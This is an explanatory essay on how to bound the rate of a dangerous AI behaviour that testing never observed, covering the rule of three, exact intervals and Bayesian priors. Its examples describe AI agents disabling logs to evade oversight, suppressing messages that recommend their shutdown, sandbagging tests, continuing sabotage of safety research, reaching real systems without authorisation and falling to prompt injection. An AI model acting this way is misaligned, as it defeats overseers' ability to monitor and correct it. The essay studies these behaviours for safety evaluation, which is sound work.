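# Statistical bounds when a dangerous AI behaviour is never observed

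## Trials, rates and what it means to observe nothing

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually test it for behaviour that could do serious harm. They run the system many times, check each run, and often find no such behaviour, which leaves them with a count of zero out of N runs. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines it as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but has not yet happened in the available data. Doctors face the same problem when a new drug has produced no cases of a feared side effect, as do engineers when safety-critical software has run for a thousand hours without failing.

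A count of zero is strong evidence against high rates of the behaviour under the test conditions, but it never rules out every rate above zero. How far the result applies beyond the test depends on information that the count does not include.

Suppose a company has built an AI agent to maintain servers. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks of many steps by running commands and using software tools. Engineers rely on the servers' logs to find out afterwards what the agent did, so an agent that switched logging off could do other things unobserved. The company gives the agent 10,000 maintenance tasks and finds no attempt to disable logging.

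### The vocabulary

Each of those 10,000 runs is a *trial*, or episode, meaning one run of the system that is checked for the behaviour. An *event* is a trial in which the behaviour occurs. The *rate*, written p, is the probability that the behaviour occurs in one trial under stated conditions. The company cannot observe p directly, so it has to infer p from the 0 events it observed in 10,000 trials.

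The choice of trial affects both N and what the rate measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes an expert who sends a model a hundred hostile prompts, each based on the last reply. The prompts form a single attack campaign, which is one trial, and counting them as a hundred trials inflates N a hundredfold. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's published figures for Claude 2, an older language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that on 4 prompts the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published.

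The event needs an equally careful definition, one that settles whether turning down the level of detail in the logs counts as disabling them, and whether a failed attempt counts. In the example, any command that would stop or erase the logs counts, whether or not it works. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of language models acting against human wishes, defines the event separately for each of its 11 test scenarios. In one, the event is suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

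The *detector* is the person, program or AI judge that decides whether a trial contains an event. The rate depends partly on the detector's settings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score answers from 0 to 1 and counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. With a lower cut-off, they could have counted more events in the same answers.

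Finally, the *baseline* is the model or condition with which the developer compares a changed one, such as the previous version of the agent on the same 10,000 tasks. If the old version tried to disable logging in 40 episodes and the new one in none, the zero is informative, because the tasks evidently include situations in which an agent might try. If neither version ever tried, the developer cannot tell whether the agent behaves well or the tasks included no such situations.

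A rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur points out that changing the prompts, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) had already made this point about ordinary software. The reliability of one operating system differs greatly from site to site, so a reliability figure always describes a product in a particular environment.

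### Four claims that people confuse

A summary can easily overstate a result like "zero events in 10,000 episodes". People confuse four claims: that no event was seen, that the rate is below some number, that the behaviour will not occur in use, and that the model cannot do it.

A report that no event was seen describes past trials. Strictly, it means that the detector flagged nothing, so it needs an honest record of the trials and an account of how thoroughly anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a methods guide for reviewers of drug trials, recommends asking two questions whenever a trial reports no adverse events: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study, for how long? By itself, a report of no events is compatible with a wide range of rates. By Kaur's figures, 10,000 independent trials would produce no events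 36.8% of the time if the agent's true rate were 1 in 10,000, and 90.5% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the standard warning to medical researchers against reading too much into finding nothing. Taken literally, the title slightly overstates the point. If a behaviour has a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of never seeing it in 10,000 trials is only about 1 in 22,000, so never seeing it is very good evidence against rates that high.

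This reasoning supports the claim that the rate is below some number, given a confidence level and some assumptions about how the trials ran. With those in place, a standard approximation, 3/N, gives the company an upper bound of 0.03% at 95% confidence. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made a prediction in this form in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They registered in advance the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%, their threshold for detection. The hypothesis does not rule out new kinds of misaligned behaviour below that rate.

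Concluding that the behaviour will not occur in use also requires an assumption linking the test to that use and an estimate of how much use there will be. Suppose the agent tries to disable logging only when log files have filled the disk and are blocking its task. If none of the 10,000 test tasks involves a full disk, the test will record no attempts, but attempts will be frequent in use if customers' disks often fill up. Kaur makes the general point that observing no cases of a behaviour on one kind of input places no upper limit on its rate on another kind, unless some further assumption connects them.

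This happens in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw zero cases in the first versions of their scenarios, and had to modify the scenarios deliberately before they could get any behaviour to study. The early zeros were facts about those early scenarios. (The later events have a weakness of their own. As the researchers say, a scenario that someone has tuned until a model misbehaves may show only that people can manipulate models into almost anything, which is some way from showing that the behaviour will turn up in ordinary work.)

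A test built from real traffic does better, though it can still be far off. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For one kind, calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

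The number of clean trials is least helpful in supporting a claim that the model is unable to do something. A model that is able to do it but rarely does will produce a clean test nearly as often as a model that is unable, so by Kaur's reckoning a clean result barely shifts the odds between the two, however large N is, while one reproducible event shifts them a great deal. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models that had been through safety training. When they took one answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one that the judge scored as harmful. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 10,000 chances to err on each request, but the gap is large enough to make it a poor inference that a model can't do something because it refused.

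In a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

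A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore needs evidence that the test would have elicited the ability if the model had it. Kaur proposes running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and publishing the success rate. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate.

### What the simplest calculation assumes

The step from zero events in 10,000 trials to a bound of 0.03% rests on five assumptions.

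- The trials are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about another. Test writers often generate prompts from a modest number of templates, and near-copies of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together.
- The rate is constant. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than they changed when a new model arrived, perhaps partly because OpenAI altered the models' standing instructions along the way.
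- The detector is perfect. Järviniemi and colleagues refined their AI judges until misclassifications were rare, but a single missed event is enough to make a count of zero false.
- Test conditions are like those of use. Developers tend to choose test tasks for their difficulty, and models sometimes infer that they are in a test and behave differently.
- The developer defined the behaviour in advance. An agent that forged log entries and left logging switched on would not disturb the company's zero.

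*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next output shows a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. A bound on logging attempts gives no information about that probability.

The errors can make a clean test look stronger or weaker than it is. Near-duplicate prompts and a detector that misses events both make it look stronger. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also finds that assuming independence can become very optimistic as failure-free tests accumulate. A clean test full of deliberately provocative tasks may be stronger than it looks, because ordinary use offers fewer provocations. The calculation still holds when tasks vary, as long as the company draws them at random from the work the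 agent will actually do, but it is less reliable if the rate drifts after the test.

### A confidence bound is not a probability of safety

Suppose the assumptions hold, and the company announces with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, or a 95% probability that the agent is safe. Many readers will draw the first conclusion, and some will also draw the second. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population researchers have examined, including people with long experience.

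The 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey and colleagues (2015) use the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever the true value is. If a great many companies each tested their own agent on 10,000 tasks and computed an upper bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than their agent's true rate. For any one company, the true rate is either above its bound or not. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

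The probability that an agent with a clean record is bad differs from the confidence bound because it also depends on how likely the agent was to be bad before the test. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents, half never touch logging and half try to disable it in 1 episode out of 2,000. About 0.67% of the bad agents will complete 10,000 trials without an event, so three or four of them will have clean records, along with the 500 good agents. The probability that an agent with a clean record is bad is then about 0.7%. If 990 of the 1,000 agents were bad instead, about seven bad agents and all 10 good ones would have clean records, and the probability would be about 40%, even though the confidence bound is 0.03% in both cases.

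Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the second quantity, using the Bayesian method. This method starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the rate before the trials, and updates it to a *posterior*, which expresses beliefs after them. The result is a probability for what people want to know, but whoever uses the method must defend the prior. They add that the two methods generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior is extremely strong, as it is for the 990 bad agents. With either method, somebody must also decide what rate is tolerable before calling the agent safe, and that depends on how much harm one event does and how often the agent will run.

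### Why scale matters

An agent that tries to disable logging once in a million episodes would pass the company's test 99% of the time. Run it a million times a day and it will produce, on average, one event a day. Angell and colleagues use these same figures for harmful answers, and note that people query language models billions of times a day. (An average of one does not mean one every day. The chance of at least one event on a given day is about 63%; some days have none and others several.)

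Aviation has used this arithmetic for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. The company's bound is far looser. Its clean test cannot exclude a rate of 0.03% at 95% confidence, and at that rate a million episodes a day would include about 300 attempts to disable logging.

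## The rule of three and exact upper bounds

The 0.03% bound for the server agent comes from the probability that the agent never tries to disable logging in N episodes. If it tries with probability p in each episode, it leaves logging alone in that episode with probability 1 − p. When the episodes are independent, it leaves logging alone in all N with probability (1 − p)^N.

With 10,000 episodes this probability falls from 37% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 to almost nothing at 1 in 1,000. At some rate in between it is exactly 5%, and that rate is the 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. To find the bound, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

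(1 − p)^N = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/N)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

With N = 10,000, the exact 95% upper bound on p is 0.02995%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) uses logarithms to derive the shortcut 3/N. Taking natural logs of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so N × p is about 3 and p is about 3/N.

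Rounding ln 0.05 from −2.996 to −3 and replacing −ln(1 − p) with the slightly smaller p both raise the bound slightly. So 3/N is never below the exact bound, and using it errs on the side of caution.

For another confidence level, replace 0.05 with the matching figure. At 90% confidence the logarithm of 0.10 is −2.3 and the bound is about 2.3/N. At 99% the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6 and the bound is about 4.6/N. These are the exact values:

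| Clean trials (N) | 90% bound | 95% bound | 95% bound as a fraction | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.28% | 2.95% | 1 in 34 | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.230% | 0.299% | 1 in 334 | 0.459% |
| 10,000 | 0.0230% | 0.0300% | 1 in 3,339 | 0.0460% |
| 100,000 | 0.00230% | 0.00300% | 1 in 33,381 | 0.00461% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000230% | 0.000300% | 1 in 333,809 | 0.000461% |

Cutting the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean trials, at every confidence level.

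### The rule in medicine, and how accurate it is

In their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to doctors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* retells their example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. The old agent would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report is very weak evidence that the new one is safer.

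Eypasch and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder a decade later in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on one such series.

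They gave the rule for samples of more than 30. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy re-examined its derivation and small-sample accuracy, and offered the variant 3/(N + 1), which comes from a Bayesian argument. The change makes no practical difference for the 167 patients. In a letter responding to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Richard Browne reported that the rule overstates the exact bound by 20% or more below 9 trials, by 7.8% at 20 trials and by about 2% at 80. He proposed 3/(N + 1.7) as a closer fit. For tests of AI systems with hundreds or thousands of trials, the rule's error is too small to matter.

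Browne's letter also mistakenly prints the exact formula with 0.95 instead of 0.05, which gives a bound about 58 times too low. Winkler corrected the error in his reply and argued that people need to understand the calculation more than they need another simple rule.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The confidence interval most people learn is the observed rate plus or minus a margin calculated from that rate. When the observed rate is zero, the margin is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The common approximate methods therefore fail when a study has no adverse events, and researchers often left the interval out, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) pointed out to emergency physicians.

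Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that still works when the observed count is zero. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation, and its intervals contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful answers from language models. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a probability of 2.5%.

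With zero events, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit solves (1 − p)^N = 0.025, which gives 1 − 0.025^(1/N), or about 3.7/N. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% on the upper side, which gives the equation at the start of this section. The rule of three therefore approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, and software that reports two-sided intervals by default will give an upper limit about 23% higher. For the server agent, the one-sided bound is 0.030% and the two-sided upper limit is 0.037%.

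A one-sided bound suits a safety claim because the only worry is that the rate might be too high. But the developer should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided bound before seeing the results. A developer who would have reported a two-sided interval if the behaviour had occurred, but switches to 3/N when it doesn't, reports a smaller upper bound than the original method allows.

The method also works when a test produces a few events. One event in N trials raises the one-sided 95% bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. Nazeri and colleagues plotted 99% confidence intervals for repeated answers to one fixed prompt. They saw no harmful answers at the lower of two randomness settings and four at the higher. At the higher setting, the limits jumped as the harmful answers appeared, so more trials do not always lower the bound.

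### How many clean trials to plan for

The same equation gives the number of trials, N, that a developer needs. To exclude a rate p at 95% confidence, (1 − p)^N must be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials in which the behaviour never occurs.

| Rate to exclude | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
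| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Serious misbehaviour does occur at rates near the bottom of this table. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. That is about 2 per 100,000. A test of 10,000 episodes would miss a behaviour with that rate 81% of the time. (The company later found a fourth incident among transcripts that the scan had missed.)

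A test that allows no events will also fail many good systems. Suppose a developer wants to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 and runs 2,995 trials. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of producing at least one event and failing. If the developer instead runs about 4,740 trials and allows one event, a pass excludes the same rate with the same confidence, and the same agent passes 92% of the time. The developer has to include this allowance in the plan from the start, because adding it after seeing an event relaxes the test.

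Comparing the harm rates of two models takes far more data than putting a bound on one, so a test big enough to certify a model against a common harm may be much too small to show that the model has improved. By Kaur's calculation, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. Excluding a rate of 1% in a single model takes 299 prompts, none of which produces a harmful response.

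### False certification in current test suites

Kaur used these formulas to audit eight widely used suites of test prompts, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of producing no recorded harm on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, and a 59.4% chance on the 520 in AdvBench. Reducing the chance of such a false certification below 5% at that rate takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. At a true rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

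If the behaviour never appears on AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. On the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. The bound and the false-certification figure come from the same equation, so a model whose true rate is exactly 0.57% has a 5% chance of never showing the behaviour on AdvBench.

The audit covers only the length of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, and the suites test different things. One suite's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too readily, while the 2,100-prompt suite consists of multiple-choice questions. Each calculation also treats every prompt as an independent trial, which makes the suites look better than they are.

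### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound does not directly answer a question that often comes up, namely how strongly a clean result favours one particular rate over another. For this Kaur uses the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the result if the model has the worse rate, divided by its probability if the model has the better one. For a clean test of N trials it is

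[(1 − worse rate) / (1 − better rate)]^N

A ratio of 1 favours neither rate, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours the better rate. Multiplying the odds someone held before the test by the ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

A clean run on AdvBench barely helps distinguish a harm rate of 0.001 from one of 0.0005. A model with the higher rate produces a clean run 59.4% of the time and a model with the lower rate 77.1% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

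The evidence is weak mainly because 520 prompts are too few for a harm this rare. It is weak only in small part because the two rates are close. Even if the alternative model had a rate of zero, the ratio would be 0.59, and the probability of the worse model would fall only from 50% to 37%.

For a common harm, the same clean run is strong evidence. With a worse rate of 1% and a better rate of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and a 50% probability that the model has the worse rate falls to about 7%. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of harmful answers expected at the worse rate. At 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five, so seeing none is surprising. At 0.01%, the expected number is about 0.05, so nearly every test of that size finds none, whichever model is tested.

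The 95% bound can also be understood as a likelihood ratio. Wesley Eddings, in a second letter about *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, observed that a clean test is one-twentieth as likely at the exact bound as it would be if the rate were zero. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test is.

Kaur then compares the evidence from a clean run, in which no harm is observed, with the evidence from a single observed harm. For 520 prompts, and a better rate half the worse one, the two are equally strong when the worse rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. A single harm is the stronger evidence below that rate, and a clean run is stronger above it. At 1 in 1,000, for example, one harm in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the worse rate, while a clean run gives 0.77, which is equivalent to about 1.3 in favour of the better rate. The rate at which the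 two are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so at 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million.

With 520 prompts, even a single harm favours the better rate when the worse rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000, because the worse rate would then predict more than one. At 1%, then, Kaur is right that seeing no harms is stronger evidence than seeing one, but both results are reassuring. The comparison is also only between two rates, not between a model that can do harm and one that can't.

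How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes and on prior beliefs. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. If the better rate is again half the worse one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the worse rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

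Kaur assumes that budgets limit a benchmark to about 100,000 independent prompts, and concludes that below a certain rate, no feasible benchmark of this kind can certify a model. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from a single model, but these came from only 313 requests and so were far from equivalent to three million independent prompts.

Using a procedure that good and bad models respond to very differently is better than adding prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an expert attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack has a ratio of 0.11, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.001 with 0.0005. If the attack succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would be no evidence, so a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test. The percentages are invented, and measuring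 the real ones is hard, especially for acceptable models.

### Why "0%" needs a denominator

An observed harm rate of 0% in 10 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%. With 100,000 trials, the upper bound falls to 0.003%. Readers cannot tell these results apart unless the report gives the number of trials. They also may not know whether the count was zero, because a small number of events can round to 0%.

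In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count and an exact denominator. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports zeros of both kinds. One comes from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to obey. Anthropic tried attacks on the model in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each and its strongest safeguards switched on, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the result, including the 129, but zero successes in 129 environments are not enough to support that headline. They give an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such environments in which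 an attack would succeed. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each environment are too similar to count as independent trials.

Anthropic also reported that, with the same safeguards, attacks on its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in one environment out of 129. A system with a true rate of 1 in 129 would score zero about 37% of the time, so the drop from one to zero is no real evidence of progress. The difference is clear without the safeguards. With both models set to reason before acting, attacks succeeded in 11 environments against Opus 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. The zero is therefore a result for the model and its safeguards combined. The 2.3% bound applies to attacks like those in the test, because Anthropic chose the environments rather than drawing them at random from ordinary browsing.

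The rule of three also applies to perfect scores. Opus 5 was 100% harmless on 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules. That is a count of zero harmful responses, so the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is about 1%.

The document reports other zero counts without a denominator. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and reports finding no deliberate underperformance on tests, no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception, but it does not give the number of completions (individual model outputs) that it monitored. The total must be above 40,000, because Anthropic describes at least four attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and says that such attempts made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The upper bound on the rate of the behaviours it never saw would then be below 0.0075%, if the completions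 were independent and the monitor would have caught every case.

The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reprinted, tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. The institute reports no sabotage when the model started from scratch. When the model had to continue work in which sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.49% for the rate, treating the samples as independent. Readers cannot calculate an interval for the more important result, the zero, because the institute does not give the number of runs.

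## How prior beliefs change the conclusion

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, an agent with a clean record had a 0.7% or about 40% probability of being bad, depending on how many agents were bad to begin with. That example allowed only two possible rates, but a real prior has to cover every rate from 0 to 1.

### The Beta prior

Statisticians usually describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density at each rate p is proportional to

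p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). As *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* explains, holding a Beta(a, b) prior is like having already seen a events in a + b trials. Beta(1, 999) would suit someone who had watched 1,000 trials and seen one event.

The updated density at each rate p is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the test result at that rate. If the behaviour never appears in N trials, that probability is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying by it changes only the exponent of (1 − p), so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + N). Each trial in which the behaviour appeared would add 1 to a instead of b.

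The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has the same density at every rate. After N clean trials it becomes Beta(1, N + 1), with 95% of its probability below 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)), or about 3/N. Its mean, which is also the probability of an event in the next trial, is 1/(N + 2). For the server agent, with 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.03% and the mean is about 0.01%. The rule of three gives practically the same bound, but anyone who really holds the uniform prior can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, which the confidence bound alone doesn't justify.

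*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this flat prior as common in safety work and calls its starting mean of one half generally conservative. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a similar prior for language models when there are no earlier results.

### Why ignorance priors disagree at zero

The uniform prior is only one of several that statisticians use to express ignorance. Another, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has more of its probability near 0 and near 1. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3). After 10,000 clean trials they give these results:

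| Prior | 95% bound | Bound for N = 10,000 | Mean for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | about 3.0/N | 0.030% | 0.010% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | about 1.9/N | 0.019% | 0.005% |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | about 1.5/N | 0.015% | 0.003% |

Running more trials without an event does not narrow the relative gap between the bounds that different priors give. Near zero, the shape of the posterior depends on a plus the number of events, and the number of trials only sets the scale. With no events, the shape therefore depends on a alone. The uniform prior's bound is about 56% higher than Jeffreys' after ten thousand clean trials, and still 56% higher after ten million. Observing events does narrow the gap, to 21% after one event and about 4% after ten.

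Smaller values of a give even lower bounds. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), the server agent's bound would be about 1 in 3 million. Kerman points out that a prior of this kind can give near-certainty that the rate is tiny after a single clean trial, although statisticians often present such priors as noninformative. In the limiting case, Beta(0, 0), a clean test does not produce a valid posterior.

There is no neutral way to choose among these priors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common ignorance priors only the uniform and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. This agreement is a reason to prefer them only if the rule of three is already the standard. Kerman chose 1/3 because it puts roughly equal posterior probability above and below the observed rate, but this holds only with at least one event and at least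 one non-event, since an observed rate of zero leaves all the probability above it whatever the prior.

### The case for using what is already known

Winkler, Smith and Fryback conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an analyst with a count of zero should use an informative prior, built from what people already know, instead of looking for an ignorance prior. They object to the symmetric priors because each gives half its probability to rates above 50%. A company with a uniform prior would have to believe, before the test, that there is a 50% chance its agent tries to disable logging in more than half of episodes.

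A new contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its risk at 1.8%. Suppose that, before seeing this result, a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and was 95% sure that the risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both beliefs. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%. If the prior mean stays at 0.15% and the strength of the prior varies from 1 imaginary patient to 5,000, the bound never rises above 0.4%.

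Winkler and colleagues also argue that an estimate chosen for caution can mislead when used in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed the probability that she was ill, which depends on the test's false-positive rate. Estimating that rate with the rule of three gave a probability of illness of about 2%, while using an informative prior and the posterior mean gave about 5%. The cautious, higher false-positive rate therefore understated the probability that she was ill. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, and report the whole posterior distribution.

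The obvious objection is that the answer now depends on the prior. In the contrast-agent example, the same 167 patients give a bound of 1.8% or 0.11%, depending on beliefs that another doctor might not share. One reply is that an ignorance prior is also a choice, and often a less believable one. That is true, but the example has another weakness. The doctor stated only two beliefs, and the rest of the prior came from the choice of a Beta distribution. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives a probability of about 45% to risks below 1 in 10 billion, which the doctor never stated and patient records could not support. Much of the reduction in the bound comes from that part of the distribution.

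### Belief in a rate of exactly zero

No Beta prior with a and b above zero can lead to the conclusion that a behaviour never happens. Such a prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, so p = 0 has zero probability both before and after the test, however many trials pass without the behaviour. To allow for the possibility that the behaviour never happens, a prior must give p = 0 some probability of its own. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) traces this idea to Jeffreys's work more than 100 years ago.

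Software engineers have a practical reason to consider a failure rate of exactly zero, because a program without faults has one. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes one camp that runs realistic tests to estimate a failure rate, and another that uses inspections, careful development and formal proof to argue that the program has no faults. If the argument for no faults succeeds, it is worth more than an estimated rate, since a fault-free program stays safe however long people use it, while any positive rate eventually produces a failure.

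They think a high probability of perfection, say above 90%, is plausible only in narrow cases. The program may do something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines that people have checked exhaustively. Or the claim may cover only one kind of failure, which a formal proof excludes. Even then, they want statistics on how often the same methods have missed faults before, and almost nobody collects them. Testing is still worthwhile, because being 99% sure that a program is perfect gives no indication of how bad it could be if it isn't. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software contained a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

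How much a clean test strengthens belief in exact zero depends on which other rates seemed possible. Suppose the server agent completes 100,000 clean episodes, and the company had given a probability of 50% to a rate of exactly zero. At a rate of zero a clean test is certain. Write L for the average probability of a clean test over all the positive rates, weighted by the prior. The belief in exact zero is then

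0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × L) = 1 / (1 + L)

If the company spreads the other 50% uniformly over rates from 0 to 1, L is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.00001, and its belief that the rate is exactly zero rises to 99.999%. Suppose it instead spreads the other 50% evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from 1 in 100 million up to 1, so that each tenfold range gets an equal share. L is then about 0.34, and its belief that the rate is exactly zero rises only to about 74%.

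| Clean trials (N) | Belief in exact zero, other half uniform | Belief in exact zero, other half even over the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.99999% | 91% |

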